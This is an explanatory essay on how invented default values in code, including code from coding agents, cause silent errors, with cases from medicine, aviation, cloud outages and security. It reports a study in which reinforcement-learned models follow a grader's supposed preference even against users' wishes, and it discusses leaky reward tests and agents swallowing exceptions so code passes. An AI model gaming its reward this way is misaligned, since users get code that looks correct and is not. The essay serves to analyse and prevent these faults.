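The values of a and b for commercial models are not public, but there are hints that weak tests are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks of the kind used in reinforcement learning. The audit found that 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. This includes wrong solutions of every kind, not only those with defaults.

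Tests in everyday projects also tend to skip error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. It found that error-handling code, such as `try` and `catch` blocks, was the most consistently under-tested, with miss rates of up to 86% in Java and 81% in Python. If training tests have similar gaps, b will be small.

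A default can pass tests and still be wrong for some users. In one task from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a model had to make pylint, a linter for Python, follow a standard for where programs store their data. The model's code read the storage location from an environment variable and otherwise used a fixed Linux path. That path doesn't suit Windows, but the code would pass tests that run only on Linux.

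The best experimental support for the training hypothesis comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research took copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. They trained pairs of copies on invented documents to give the two copies opposite beliefs about which coding style the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output during training, would score higher. They then compared the code that each copy wrote.

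Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later copies followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly than the earlier ones, even where the documents said that users or developers wanted the opposite. One of the three styles was "defensive coding", which usually means adding checks and error handling, but Højmark and colleagues give the trend as an average over all three. The experiment doesn't show that real graders prefer defensive code, but it does support one step in the argument, that reinforcement learning can make a model write what it believes will score well.

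Twiss suspects a different training signal, the user's acceptance of suggested code. If AI companies treat accepted code as successful and train on it, a user who keeps a program because it runs helps train the next model to write programs that run. Inexperienced users would have the strongest effect because they are the least likely to notice an invented column. This is also a guess, since outsiders don't know how much weight the companies give to acceptance.

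Agents may also have learned the habit from code written by people, before any training on feedback. Programming lessons commonly teach `.get` as the way to avoid a `KeyError`, and some, like the Programiz page described earlier, supply an invented value to show the syntax. Nothing in a short lesson depends on that value, but a model trained on many such examples could easily repeat the pattern in a program where the value matters.

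If agents copy defaults from human code, they should write them about as often as humans do. This fits Parris's study, which found similar fallback counts for agents and humans. Copying alone wouldn't explain why agents swallow more exceptions than humans, but a reward for code that runs could. Both causes may contribute, but the counts are too small and the comparison too loose to distinguish between them.

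### An experiment to separate the causes

Parris suggests giving the same structured coding tasks to base models, which have learned only to predict text, and to models further trained on human feedback. If the base models already write as many defaults that invent data, the defaults come from the text they were trained on. If the base models write fewer, human feedback is the likelier cause.

That comparison can't separate the effects of rewarding a model for passing tests from those of rewarding it for users' acceptance, because a finished commercial model may have been trained with both rewards. Separating them would require training several copies of one base model, each with a single reward.

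| Proposed cause | Expected result | Change that should reduce the defaults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tutorials and other human code | the base model already writes them | different examples in the text it learns from |
| tests that reward code which runs | they increase after training on tests | tests that demand an error when a required field is missing |
| users' acceptance | they increase after training on accepted code | acceptance data only from users who checked the output |

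*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* offers a design for the second row. Its experiment, with a plan registered in advance, examines how models change when they train against tests that reward wrong code. It builds on an audit that called for comparing faulty tests with corrected ones, using the same amount of computing. A similar study of defaults would train one group of models on tests that pass any program that finishes, and another on tests that fail a program for inventing a required value. The existing experiment used small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained them for only 400 steps. A defaults study at that scale would leave open whether the result holds for the much larger models behind commercial agents.

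Base models continue text and don't reliably follow instructions, so each task should be an unfinished function with a schema above it, which both kinds of model can complete. Tasks should come in pairs. In one, the missing field is a required measurement, and the code should raise an error or return an explicit missing value. In the other, the missing entry belongs to a complete tally, so 0 is correct. Without the second task, a model that never used defaults would get a perfect score. Researchers could run each program on a record with the field removed and count the invented values directly, which none of the studies above did.

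## How to decide whether a default is safe

A reviewer can't judge a default from the lookup alone. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Is there a written rule for what a missing value means, and does the default match it?
2. Is the value a choice that the program's owner may make, or a fact about the world?
3. Could a fault also have caused the gap?
4. Does the program only display the value, or does it also compute with it, store it or act on it?
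5. If the default is wrong, is the error on the safe side, and will anyone notice?

A default is harmless if it either matches the written rule or is the owner's to choose, and if no fault could leave the same value missing without anyone noticing. Any other default is a guess. Whether the guess is tolerable depends on what the program does with the value and what happens if the value is wrong.

### What a missing value means

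The rule for what a missing value means may be in a schema, an outside service's documentation, or an agreement between two teams. Programmers often call this the data's contract. If a shop's contract is to omit the `discount` field when an order has no discount, `order.get("discount", 0)` fills in the value the sender meant. Without such a rule, the 0 is a guess, but it can be checked. If the item prices on the orders missing that field add up to the amount charged, there was no discount.

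A contract can also include a default that loses information. Protocol Buffers, or Protobuf, is Google's format for passing records between programs. In version 3 of its schema language, a plain number field has "implicit presence", meaning the program stores the value but not whether anyone set it. Protobuf's *Application Note* lists three possible meanings for a 0 in such a field: the sender set it to 0, the sender cleared it, or nobody ever set it. A hospital that sent pain scores this way could not tell a patient without pain from one nobody had asked.

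Implicit presence also causes trouble for updates. Yoav H asked in *Default Values vs Missing Values* (2016) how to send a message that changes only some of a record's fields. Protobuf omits zeros from fields with implicit presence, so if a nurse corrects a pain score from 5 to 0, the update contains no pain score and the old 5 stays. Programmers can now label a field `optional` to make Protobuf record whether anyone set it. Google recommends the label, and newer editions of the language track this by default.

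Protobuf has a better convention for fields that hold one of a fixed list of options. Option 0, which applies when nobody sets the field, is usually named `UNKNOWN`. That default is accurate whenever the value is missing.

### A choice or a fact

A value is a fact if somebody could prove the default wrong by measuring, looking something up or asking a person. For example, if a parcel weighs 20 kg, anyone with a scale can show that the default in `parcel.get("weight_kg", 1.0)` is wrong. A timeout, the time a program waits for a reply before giving up, is a choice. Thirty seconds may be inconvenient, but no measurement could show it to be false.

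The choice must also belong to the program's owner. A customer chooses where a parcel should go, so for the shop the address is a fact to find out. Some values can be a choice or a fact, depending on how they are used. A website's owner may choose to greet new visitors in English, but a report on visitors' languages that uses `user.get("language", "en")` counts everyone with no recorded language as an English speaker.

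A default for a setting the owner chooses can still do damage if it replaces a value the owner has already chosen. Suppose someone sets the timeout to 120 seconds but misspells the setting's name as `TIMOUT`. The program finds no timeout, uses the default of 30 seconds and cuts off long requests. Printing the settings at startup makes this mistake easy to find.

### Gaps that faults cause

A default can match the contract and still be wrong, because a fault may produce the same gap as a legitimate absence. Suppose an accounting service omits `invoices` when a customer has nothing to pay. A program that asks about a customer could get any of these replies:

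```python
{"customer": "C-88", "invoices": ["A-102"]}   # one unpaid invoice
{"customer": "C-88"}                          # nothing to pay
{"error": "too many requests"}                # the request failed
```

`reply.get("invoices", [])` returns an empty list for both the second and third replies. If the request fails, the program reports that the customer owes nothing. The default is safe if the program first checks that the request succeeded.

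How suspicious a gap is depends on how often the value is legitimately missing. Let f be the share of requests that fail, and q the share of successful replies that have no invoices. Then

```
share of gaps caused by a fault = f / (f + (1 − f)q)
```

If one request in a thousand fails and 20% of customers owe nothing, failed requests cause about 0.5% of the missing values. That share rises to about 9% if only 1% of customers owe nothing, and to 100% if every customer owes something. A default is therefore most dangerous in a field that almost every record has, though a programmer may think it hardly matters there because the program will seldom use it.

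These are long-run averages, and faults tend to come in bursts. During an outage, f is close to 1, so the program reports that nobody owes anything.

### What the program does with the value

The word "Unknown" on a screen does little harm, because the reader can see that the value is missing. This applies only to labels that nobody could mistake for data. An invented potassium reading of 4.0 misleads a doctor even if the program only displays it.

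An outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, shows how much the use of a value matters. Cloudflare scores requests from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human), and its customers can write rules that block requests with low scores. Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores* defines 0 as "not computed" and warns that it doesn't mean the request is safe or human.

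On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file broke Cloudflare's bot scoring. An older version of its proxy, the software that handles requests on their way to a website, kept running and gave all traffic a score of 0 (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors, while those whose rules didn't use it saw no effect.

The documentation defines 0 as a special value, but a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks 0. This 0 is safe only if every program that uses the score checks for it. The same is true of the −1 that some programmers write for a missing potassium result.

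### Which error is safer, and who will notice

If a shop has no stock count for an item, `stock.get(item_id, 0)` makes the item appear sold out, and the shop may lose a sale. A default of 10 could lead the shop to take money for goods it doesn't have, so 0 is the safer guess, though both numbers are invented. A default of 0 is expensive for prices, because with `item.get("price", 0)` the shop gives away any item whose price is missing.

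Whether anyone notices a wrong default depends partly on who it harms. A supplier whose goods never sell will ask why, and so will a customer who can see the item on a shelf. Customers who get something free have less reason to complain, so the shop may not find out until someone checks the accounts.

It isn't always obvious which default is safe. Refusing access by default is an old principle of computer security. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that this principle assumes a system whose purpose is to provide information, where a refused user is no worse off than before. When software controls machinery, refusing access can leave the user worse off.

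He gives the example of a heating system in the Finnish city of Lappeenranta. An attack cut off its internet connection, and the heaters restarted to try to restore it. Because the attack continued, they kept restarting until the heating shut down. Restarting is a reasonable response to a lost connection in many programs, but here the safe response was to keep heating.

### Twelve lookups

The table applies the questions to some common lookups. Its answers are for an ordinary shop or office program with no written rules about missing values except those in the table. A feature flag is a setting that turns a new feature on or off.

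| Lookup | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `counts.get(word, 0) + 1` | safe | during a count, an absent word is one the program has not met yet |
| `settings.get("page_size", 50)` | safe | the owner may choose any size |
| `flags.get("new_checkout", False)` | safe while the old checkout still works | the owner may choose, and customers keep what they had |
| `customer.get("city", "Unknown")` | safe on a screen, unsafe in stored data | a reader recognises the label, but a program takes it for a city |
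| `person.get("middle_name", "")` | safe for printing a name, unsafe for matching people | `""` can mean either that the person has no middle name or that nobody asked |
| `user.get("consent", False)` | safe for deciding whether to send a newsletter, unsafe for counting refusals | the person may miss a newsletter, but has not refused it |
| `stock.get(item_id, 0)` | tolerable if the program also reports the gap | the guess may lose a sale, but promises nothing |
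| `reply.get("invoices", [])` | unsafe until the program has checked that the request succeeded | an error message has no invoices either |
| `address.get("country", "US")` | unsafe | the country is a fact, and the guess looks like a real answer |
| `order.get("tax_rate", 0)` | unsafe | 0 is a real rate for some goods, so the invoice looks correct |
| `item.get("price", 0)` | unsafe | the shop gives the item away |
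| `parcel.get("weight_kg", 1.0)` | unsafe | the weight is a fact, and the shop may pay the wrong postage |

A contract that defines what a missing field means can change some of these verdicts. If an American shop's order form omits the country for every domestic address and has always required one for foreign addresses, then `"US"` is the correct default for a missing country. The reviewer still has to check whether the field could be missing for another reason, such as an import from a partner that names it `country_code`.

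A feature flag's default can become unsafe over time. Off is the cautious value when the new checkout is a week old and the old one still works. Two years later, the old checkout may no longer calculate tax correctly, and a failure to load the flags would send every customer back to it. At that point, the team should delete the flag.

### When the same line changes verdict

Suppose a property company wants to know whether any of 500 inspection reports mentions asbestos. An agent writes this program:

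```python
counts = {}
for path in paths:
    try:
        with open(path) as report:
            text = report.read().lower()
    except OSError:
        continue                     # skip files that won't open
    for word in text.split():
        counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1

print(counts.get("asbestos", 0))
```

The program uses the same lookup twice. Inside the loop, 0 means that the program has not found the word yet, which is true even if it has skipped files. In the last line, the reader takes 0 to mean that no report contains the word, but that follows only if the program read all 500.

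Suppose the program can't open 40 of the 500 reports, and only one of the 500 mentions asbestos. If the 40 are a random selection, there is an 8% chance that the program skips that report and prints 0. The chance is higher if the 40 are old reports in a restricted archive, because old buildings are more likely to contain asbestos. The fault is in the `continue`, several lines away from the default that turns it into a false answer, so a reviewer who checks only the last line will probably approve the code.

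A label can become unsafe when somebody reuses the code that produces it. Suppose a customer page shows "Unknown" when no city is on file, which is harmless. Later, somebody asks an agent to add a spreadsheet download of the customer list, and the agent reuses the function that prepares the page. The spreadsheet now lists "Unknown" as a city, and it may well have more customers than any real city. If another program imports the file and checks for missing cities, it finds none. The label is safe if the program adds it only when it displays the page and keeps the missing value as `None` everywhere else.

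A schema change can make an old default wrong even if the code that uses it stays the same. Suppose a shop sells only within its own country, and its shipping program reads an optional customs code with `order.get("customs_code", "")`. The empty string is correct because domestic parcels don't need a code. The shop then starts selling abroad, and a new version of the schema requires the field on every order. An order without a code is now a mistake, but the program still prints the label and the parcel gets stuck at the border. A review of the changed lines won't show the lookup, so whoever changes a schema should search for every place that reads the field.

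Values can also disappear between programs that use different versions of a schema. Protobuf's documentation describes two programs that pass a record back and forth. The first tracks whether a field has been set, and the second doesn't. The first sets the field to 0 and sends the record. The second reads the 0 correctly but leaves it out when it sends the record back, so the first program finds the field unset. If the first program then applied a default of 5, it would replace the recorded 0, even though both programs had followed their own schemas.

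### The case for tolerance

Programs have long been designed to accept imperfect input. In his 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel wrote that a program implementing the protocol should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". This became known as the robustness principle. His reason was that people might interpret the specification differently. Every such difference would have prevented strict programs from communicating, and many people credit the principle with helping the Internet succeed.

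Optional fields also let old and new versions of a program exchange records, which they often must do for a while because large systems rarely update all their programs at once. Atomic Object's *Using Protobuf, Part 2* gives the example of adding a sweetener field to a coffee order. Old code can still read the new orders, but it ignores the sweetener field. New code that reads an old order finds no sweetener field and needs a default. "No sweetener" is a true default here, because nobody could have asked for sweetener in the old version.

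Required fields make such changes harder. *optional vs required* (Deasy, 2015) recounts that Protobuf's documentation used to warn that "Required is Forever". If senders stop writing a required field, every receiver that still requires it breaks. The documentation recommended making fields optional and having the application check them. Buf, which makes Protobuf tools, also advises never using required fields. Deasy objected that the sender and receiver sometimes do both need a field.

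A program can follow this advice and still be strict about facts. The advice moves the check from the message format into the program, where a programmer can require a weight for shipping but not for a price list. An agent that treats `optional` in a schema as permission to fill in a number has skipped the check that the documentation recommended.

### How tolerated faults become permanent

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023; RFC 9413) responds to the broad reading of the robustness principle. It comes from the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the Internet's technical design. Thomson and Schinazi still want programs to survive bugs and attacks, but they no longer consider it best practice in all cases to tolerate input that the specification didn't prepare the program for.

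Their main argument is that when programs tolerate faulty messages, everyone eventually has to support the fault, whatever the specification requires. The faulty program's developers get no complaints, so they don't fix it. Developers of later programs then have to tolerate the fault too, or their users can't communicate with the faulty program.

One of their examples comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some servers dropped the connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension, an optional item that the protocol allows in any position. These servers were so common that client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid triggering the bug.

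Thomson and Schinazi observe that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. If most existing programs are strict, a new program with a fault fails at once and its developers correct it. If most are tolerant, the faulty program works, and everyone else has to tolerate the fault too. Where the specification gives no rule, Thomson and Schinazi recommend stopping with an explicit error so that faults get noticed.

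The same thing can happen with a default inside a company. Suppose a warehouse system starts leaving out the country, and the invoicing program fills in `"US"`. The invoices look fine, so nobody tells the warehouse team. The next team to use the data finds gaps, asks how invoicing handles them and copies the default. When the warehouse starts shipping to Canada, several programs label Canadian orders as US ones, and fixing the warehouse system no longer fixes them all.

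Thomson and Schinazi distinguish tolerance from extensibility. A protocol with clear rules for new or unfamiliar fields can change safely, because every program handles those fields the same way. Their criticism therefore applies to a default that a programmer made up to get past a missing value, but not to an optional field whose absence has a defined meaning.

A tolerant way of handling errors sometimes becomes part of a standard. BGP is the protocol networks use to share the routes they can offer. Its specification required a network to reset the whole connection when it received an invalid update, but many operators did something milder, such as treating the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted this practice, with precise rules for different errors. Treating a route as withdrawn is a fallback, but it doesn't invent a route, and the standard now defines when it applies.

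The recommendation depends on people being able to update the faulty programs, and some deployed software never gets updates. The board's approval was "broad but not unanimous", because people in the standards community doubted that the recommendation applied in every situation. It is easier to follow with most company data than on the Internet, since the programmer who finds a gap can often ask the team that produced the data.

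### Why "never use defaults" fails as a rule

Banning defaults would block useful ones as well as those that invent a price or a country. A word counter would fail at the first new word, every user would have to specify a page size, and new code would reject every record from before the latest field existed. The ban would be short and easy to check, but programmers would soon look for ways around it, and `or`, `except` and SQL's `COALESCE` would all still supply a value.

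Stopping can also do more harm than a default. On 12 June 2025, Google's cloud services failed around the world. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's report on the cause. A program named Service Control checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage limit. Somebody inserted a policy with unintended blank fields, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. The code for a new limit check had no error handling for blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google's engineers switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first, and one of the larger regions took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes.

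Google said it would make Service Control fail open, so that it still serves requests when a check fails. This default is sensible for a quota check, because a customer who exceeds a limit for an afternoon harms Google far less than a worldwide outage does. For a check on who may read a file, the same default would let unauthorized people read it. Google also promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default, and that default is harmless.

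Cloudflare's outage allows a more direct comparison, because two versions of its proxy loaded the same faulty file. The older version produced the false scores of 0. The newer one stopped with an error because the file exceeded its limit of 200 items, and visitors saw error pages instead of websites. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. During the repair, its engineers switched two affected services to the older version because the false scores did less harm there than the errors.

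Both companies could have checked the new data on arrival, rejected it and kept using the previous version, so neither incident is a good argument for inventing values. Cloudflare's engineers ended the main outage by restoring an earlier copy of the file, and the company now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input. A program can check data strictly on arrival, while somebody can still correct it, and tolerate errors later, when thousands of people depend on the program.

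A narrower rule keeps most of the ban's benefits by allowing a default for a fact only when the programmer can point to the part of the contract that supplies it. It permits the tally, the page size and the missing discount, and rules out the price, the country and the weight. The rule doesn't settle cases like the stock count or the quota, where the program has to act before anyone can find out the true value. Someone who knows the consequences of each error has to decide those cases, and a comment beside the default should record the reason.

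## Fields where a default can injure someone or open a system

A wrong default in some fields can do damage before anyone has a reason to verify it, because a doctor, a pilot or an access check acts on the value immediately. Reviewers should question these five lookups wherever they appear.

| Lookup | How others will read the default | Who acts on it | Dangerous error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
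| `record.get("allergies", [])` | the patient has no allergies | doctors, and programs that check prescriptions | missing a real allergy |
| `call.get("location", home_address)` | the caller is at home | ambulance crews | any wrong place |
| `user.get("is_admin", True)` | the user is an administrator | the program's access check | granting access |
| `os.environ.get("SECRET_KEY", "dev-secret")` | no outsider knows the key | the code that verifies logins | any key an outsider can find or guess |
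| `patient.get("weight_kg", 70)` | the patient weighs 70 kg | nurses, and programs that calculate doses | too high or too low |

The accidents below happened in conventional systems, and some of the wrong values came from a person's assumption or a device's design. These accidents show how an invented value can hurt people, but not how often coding agents cause such harm.

### Allergies

`record.get("allergies", [])` returns an empty list if nobody asked the patient about allergies. A doctor who reads "Allergies: none" may then prescribe penicillin to someone who reacts to it, and a program that checks prescriptions against the list will raise no alert. A false allergy can also harm the patient by steering the doctor away from the best drug, but a missed one can kill within minutes. The empty list is therefore a dangerous default, though many programmers would consider it neutral.

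FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health records from the organisation HL7, can keep "none" and "never asked" apart. It stores each allergy as a record of type `AllergyIntolerance`. A patient who has answered the question and knows of no allergy gets such a record too, with a statement to that effect in place of the substance. In shortened form:

```json
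{
  "resourceType": "AllergyIntolerance",
  "code": {"text": "No known allergy"}
}
```

TEHIK's *EE TIS Allergy IG*, a draft guide for Estonia's health system, has "no known allergy" stored as its own record. If nobody asked the patient about allergies, that record doesn't exist. Oracle's documentation for its health records also gives narrower statements, such as "No latex allergy" and "No known drug allergies".

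FHIR has a second method, which SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* describes. The sender transmits an empty list with a code, `emptyReason`, that explains why it is empty. The codes include:

- `nilknown`: somebody looked into the matter and knows of nothing to list.
- `notasked`: nobody has asked.
- `unavailable`: nobody can get the information, for example because the patient is unconscious.
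- `withheld`: the sender has left the contents out for privacy.

In a note to an early edition of the standard, HL7 advised against the second method for "no known allergies", so that one search of the `AllergyIntolerance` records would find everything. According to a developers' discussion, *no known allergies/medications/problems*, a list can also carry only one reason, so it cannot record both "no known drug allergies" and "no known food allergies".

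The two methods have confused developers. Hay (2019), in *Empty lists*, complained that the standard recommended both. Nizamov (2021), in *Searching for a negated result*, understood the standard to recommend `notasked` for a patient with no known allergies. That mistake is fairly safe, because it leads somebody to ask again. The opposite mistake, recording `nilknown` for a patient nobody has asked, has the same effect as the default.

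A program that only counts allergy records can misread correct data. If a patient's only allergy record is "No known allergy", `if allergies:` treats that patient as allergic. That record can also go out of date. HL7's *AllergyIntolerance negation* records a decision to tell developers that their software should look for such records whenever it adds a new allergy, and mark them as "refuted".

For a single measurement, FHIR has a field named `dataAbsentReason`. The hospital with no potassium result could use `temp-unknown` while the sample is in the laboratory, `not-performed` if nobody did the test, or `error` if a fault lost the result.

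### Positions

An emergency service that can't locate a caller might default to the caller's home address. The address is real, so the dispatcher has little reason to doubt it and may send an ambulance to an empty house.

A default position may have caused one of the deadliest friendly-fire incidents of the war in Afghanistan. On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound guided bomb on American special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. The US military's news service confirmed the strike the same day in *Two U.S. Troops Die in 2nd 'Friendly Fire' Accident* (Rhem, 2001).

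According to anonymous defence officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, an airman on the ground changed the batteries in his GPS receiver and did not re-enter the target's coordinates. The receiver automatically displayed its own location after a battery change, and he radioed those numbers to the bomber. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) repeats a similar account from the *Washington Post*, which also cited a Pentagon source. The battery account is credible, but it is not an official finding because the military inquiry was still open when the Los Angeles Times published its article.

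The bomb killed three American soldiers and, by the newspaper's count, about 25 Afghans. The Pentagon had first reported six Afghan deaths. Flying glass injured Hamid Karzai, whom an international conference named Afghanistan's interim leader later that day.

If the account is right, the receiver correctly displayed its own position. That default is useful to a soldier who wants to know where he is, but it became false when somebody read it as the enemy's position. A blank screen would have given the airman a reason to enter the target again. Zero latitude and zero longitude, a point in the Atlantic off West Africa, probably would have too.

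### Permissions

`user.get("is_admin", False)` treats a user whose record lacks the field as an ordinary user. If that user is actually an administrator, they are denied admin access and complain. With `True` as the default, anyone whose record lacks the field gets an administrator's powers, and the people who benefit have no reason to report it.

The first lookup fails closed, meaning that it refuses the action on error, and the second fails open. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes failing open as CWE-636, *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, which covers designs that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. According to MITRE, the usual motive is to "fail functional", which keeps the product working and saves on administration and support.

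OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks to web applications. The 2025 list has a category for mishandling exceptional conditions. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* gives the weaknesses in that category, which include failing open, failing to handle a missing parameter, and catching exceptions too broadly.

Whether `False` is a safe default depends on how the programmer worded the field. `user.get("is_suspended", False)` lets in a suspended user whose record is missing the field, and `document.get("is_confidential", False)` publishes a document that nobody has classified. A reviewer therefore has to check what the program does with `False`.

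A lookup can also fail open without a second argument. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a database page with 129 vulnerabilities of this kind, includes one from 2026 in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people can connect to chat services. If a message from the Mattermost chat service arrived without its channel type, OpenClaw could process it without applying the owner's rules for direct messages. Simplified code with the same fault might look like this:

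```python
if event.get("channel_type") == "direct":
    check_direct_message_rules(event)
process(event)
```

When the channel type is missing, `.get` returns `None`, the comparison is false, and the program skips the check. A reviewer looking for suspicious default values would not find one here.

In two other entries from 2026, different faults had the same result. Grav Flex-Objects, an add-on for website software, let users with only basic access read, change and delete the contents of any directory that had no permissions set. Craft CMS, a program for running websites, treated a failed database connection as a sign that it had not been installed yet, so during a database outage it opened parts of its installer to visitors. An attacker who had prepared a session beforehand could then read passwords and secret keys, but had to wait for an outage because the fault gave no way to cause one.

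OpenClaw also installed add-ons when its security scan of them failed. Its maintainers rated that problem low severity, partly because the user could see that the scan had failed. None of these advisories attributes the faulty code to a coding agent.

### Secret keys

Many web applications give each user a signed token at login. The token contains readable data, such as the user's ID and role, and a signature that the server calculates from that data and a secret key. When a later request includes the token, the server recalculates the signature and trusts the data if the two signatures match. Anyone who knows the key can therefore create a correctly signed token with the role "admin".

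The key usually comes from an environment variable:

```python
secret_key = os.environ.get("SECRET_KEY", "dev-secret")
```

This default does no harm on a programmer's own laptop. But if whoever deploys the application forgets to set `SECRET_KEY`, the application still starts and users can log in as normal, with a key that anyone with a copy of the code can read. `os.environ["SECRET_KEY"]` would have stopped the application with a `KeyError` when it first read the setting.

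Keeping the code private doesn't help much if outsiders can guess the string. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher asked several AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for "production-ready" web applications and collected 20,656. The string `supersecretkey` appeared somewhere in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Each model also had its own common secrets, and GPT-5's most frequent was `supersecretjwt`.

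The researcher then attacked a restaurant-ordering application that GPT-5 had written. He logged in as a customer, changed the role in his token to "admin" and signed it with `supersecretjwt`. The application let him manage its orders and menu.

Invicti sells a scanner that looks for such secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it also published the applications so other researchers could check them. Its count covers any appearance of the string, for example in a settings file that a careful owner would edit before going online. The count doesn't show how many applications used the string as a fallback for a missing variable, or how many an attacker could have broken into. The models wrote each application from a prompt, without the repeated testing and editing that a coding agent does, and newer models have since replaced them.

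The researcher also found far fewer flaws of some older kinds than he expected. He attributes the repeated secrets to examples in the models' training data, which is plausible, though the test didn't examine the cause. Another common string in Invicti's findings is `your-secret-key-change-in-production`. It includes a reminder to replace it, but it still works as a key if nobody does.

### Passenger weights

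Airlines seldom weigh passengers and use standard weights instead. These defaults work because individual differences largely cancel out, but errors that are all in the same direction don't cancel. If adults' weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg around the right standard, the total for 187 passengers has a standard deviation of about 15 × √187, or 205 kg, which is little for an airliner.

On 21 July 2020, a Boeing 737 flown by the tour company TUI left Birmingham for Majorca with 187 passengers and a load sheet that understated its weight by 1,244 kg. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021), a newly upgraded check-in system had classed 38 women with the title "Miss" as children and given each a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of a woman's 69 kg. (Those differences add up to 1,292 kg, and the AAIB does not explain why this is more than 1,244 kg.)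 The system was programmed in a country where "Miss" means a child and "Ms" a woman.

Strictly, the system drew a wrong conclusion from a title instead of using a default, but the effect was the same. The crew noticed that the load sheet listed 65 children, not the 29 they expected from the flight plan. The captain thought the number was high but possible, because bookings had changed at short notice before the airline's Covid shutdown.

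Because of the low weight, the crew took off with speeds one knot too low and less engine power than their own method required. They set 88.3% of the engine's reference fan speed instead of the 88.9% that the method gave for the true weight. But they had also allowed for a 5-knot tailwind, and the air was calm. In calm air 88.2% was enough, so the AAIB concluded that the flight was safe.

The airline had known about the fault since 10 July. Staff changed "Miss" to "Ms" by hand, and from 17 July a program did so automatically, but only for passengers who had not yet checked in. The staff did not work that weekend, and online check-in opened 24 hours before the flight. Two more of the airline's flights left the UK with wrong load sheets the same day.

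An error in the other direction can also be unsafe, even though a crew that thinks its aircraft is heavier will use more power. ATSB's *Loading issue involving a Boeing 737, VH-VZO* (2014), a report by Australia's transport safety investigators, describes one such case. A travel agent booked 87 primary school children on a Qantas flight and left blank a mandatory field whose options were adult, child and infant. The form went through anyway. An employee found no children recorded and assumed that everyone in the group was an adult, although an email to staff gave the group's average age as 12.

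Each child therefore counted as 87 kg, and the load sheet overstated the aircraft's weight by 3.5 to 5 tonnes. The children were sitting together at the back, so the calculation put several tonnes too much near the tail. The crew set the stabiliser, the tail surface that balances the aircraft, to match the load sheet. At take-off the nose felt heavy and the captain had to pull hard on the controls. The aircraft exceeded its planned take-off safety speed by about 25 knots and climbed slightly less steeply than normal, but nobody was hurt.

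The same group had flown out four days earlier, also recorded as 87 adults, and that crew noticed no problem. Recording the children's ages would have fixed only part of the error, because the airline's rules applied the standard child's weight of 32 kg only up to age 11 and counted a 12-year-old as 87 kg.

### Doses

Hospital software uses many defaults, such as usual doses and times. Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013) examined 324 reports of errors involving them. The most common errors were wrong times (200 reports) and wrong doses (71), according to Health Data Management's *Study Links Medical Errors to EHR Default Values*. Often the user had failed to change a default, but sometimes the system had overwritten what the user typed or had filled in fields the user left blank.

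Two of the default-value errors caused harm that needed treatment, according to HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores “default value” EHR errors*. In one, a patient received morphine too soon after the previous dose. In the other, the default dose of a muscle relaxant was higher than the intended dose. The figures can't show how often defaults cause errors, because they cover only events that somebody noticed and reported. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority advised hospitals to consider whether staff can easily distinguish values a person entered from values the system supplied.

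A default weight is especially dangerous when a program uses it to calculate a dose. For a drug whose dose is proportional to body weight, let w be the patient's true weight and d the weight the program assumes. Then

```
dose given / correct dose = d / w
```

A default weight of 70 kg gives a 3 kg newborn 23 times the correct dose. A default of 3 kg gives that newborn the right dose, but gives a 120 kg adult 2.5% of what they need, which for an antibiotic could leave a serious infection untreated.

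No default weight in between solves the problem. If the lightest patient weighs a, the heaviest weighs b, and the default is d, the lightest gets d/a times the correct dose and the heaviest gets a dose too small by a factor of b/d. The product of these factors is b/a, which is 40 for these patients whatever the default, so reducing one error increases the other. The most even compromise, about 19 kg, gives the newborn more than six times the correct dose and the adult less than a sixth.

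## What to write in place of an unsafe default

The following invented function calculates the postage for an order and has three unsafe defaults:

```python
RATES = {"US": 4, "CA": 9}    # dollars per kg

def postage(order):
    weight = order.get("weight_kg", 1.0)
    country = order.get("country", "US")
    rate = RATES.get(country, 5)
    return weight * rate
```

A 20 kg parcel to Canada should cost $180. The function charges $9 if the order has no weight, $80 if it has no country, and $4 if it has no fields. It charges $5 per kg for a parcel to Switzerland, although nobody at the shop set that rate.

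### Let the lookup fail

The simplest repair is to use square brackets for all three lookups:

```python
def postage(order):
    return order["weight_kg"] * RATES[order["country"]]
```

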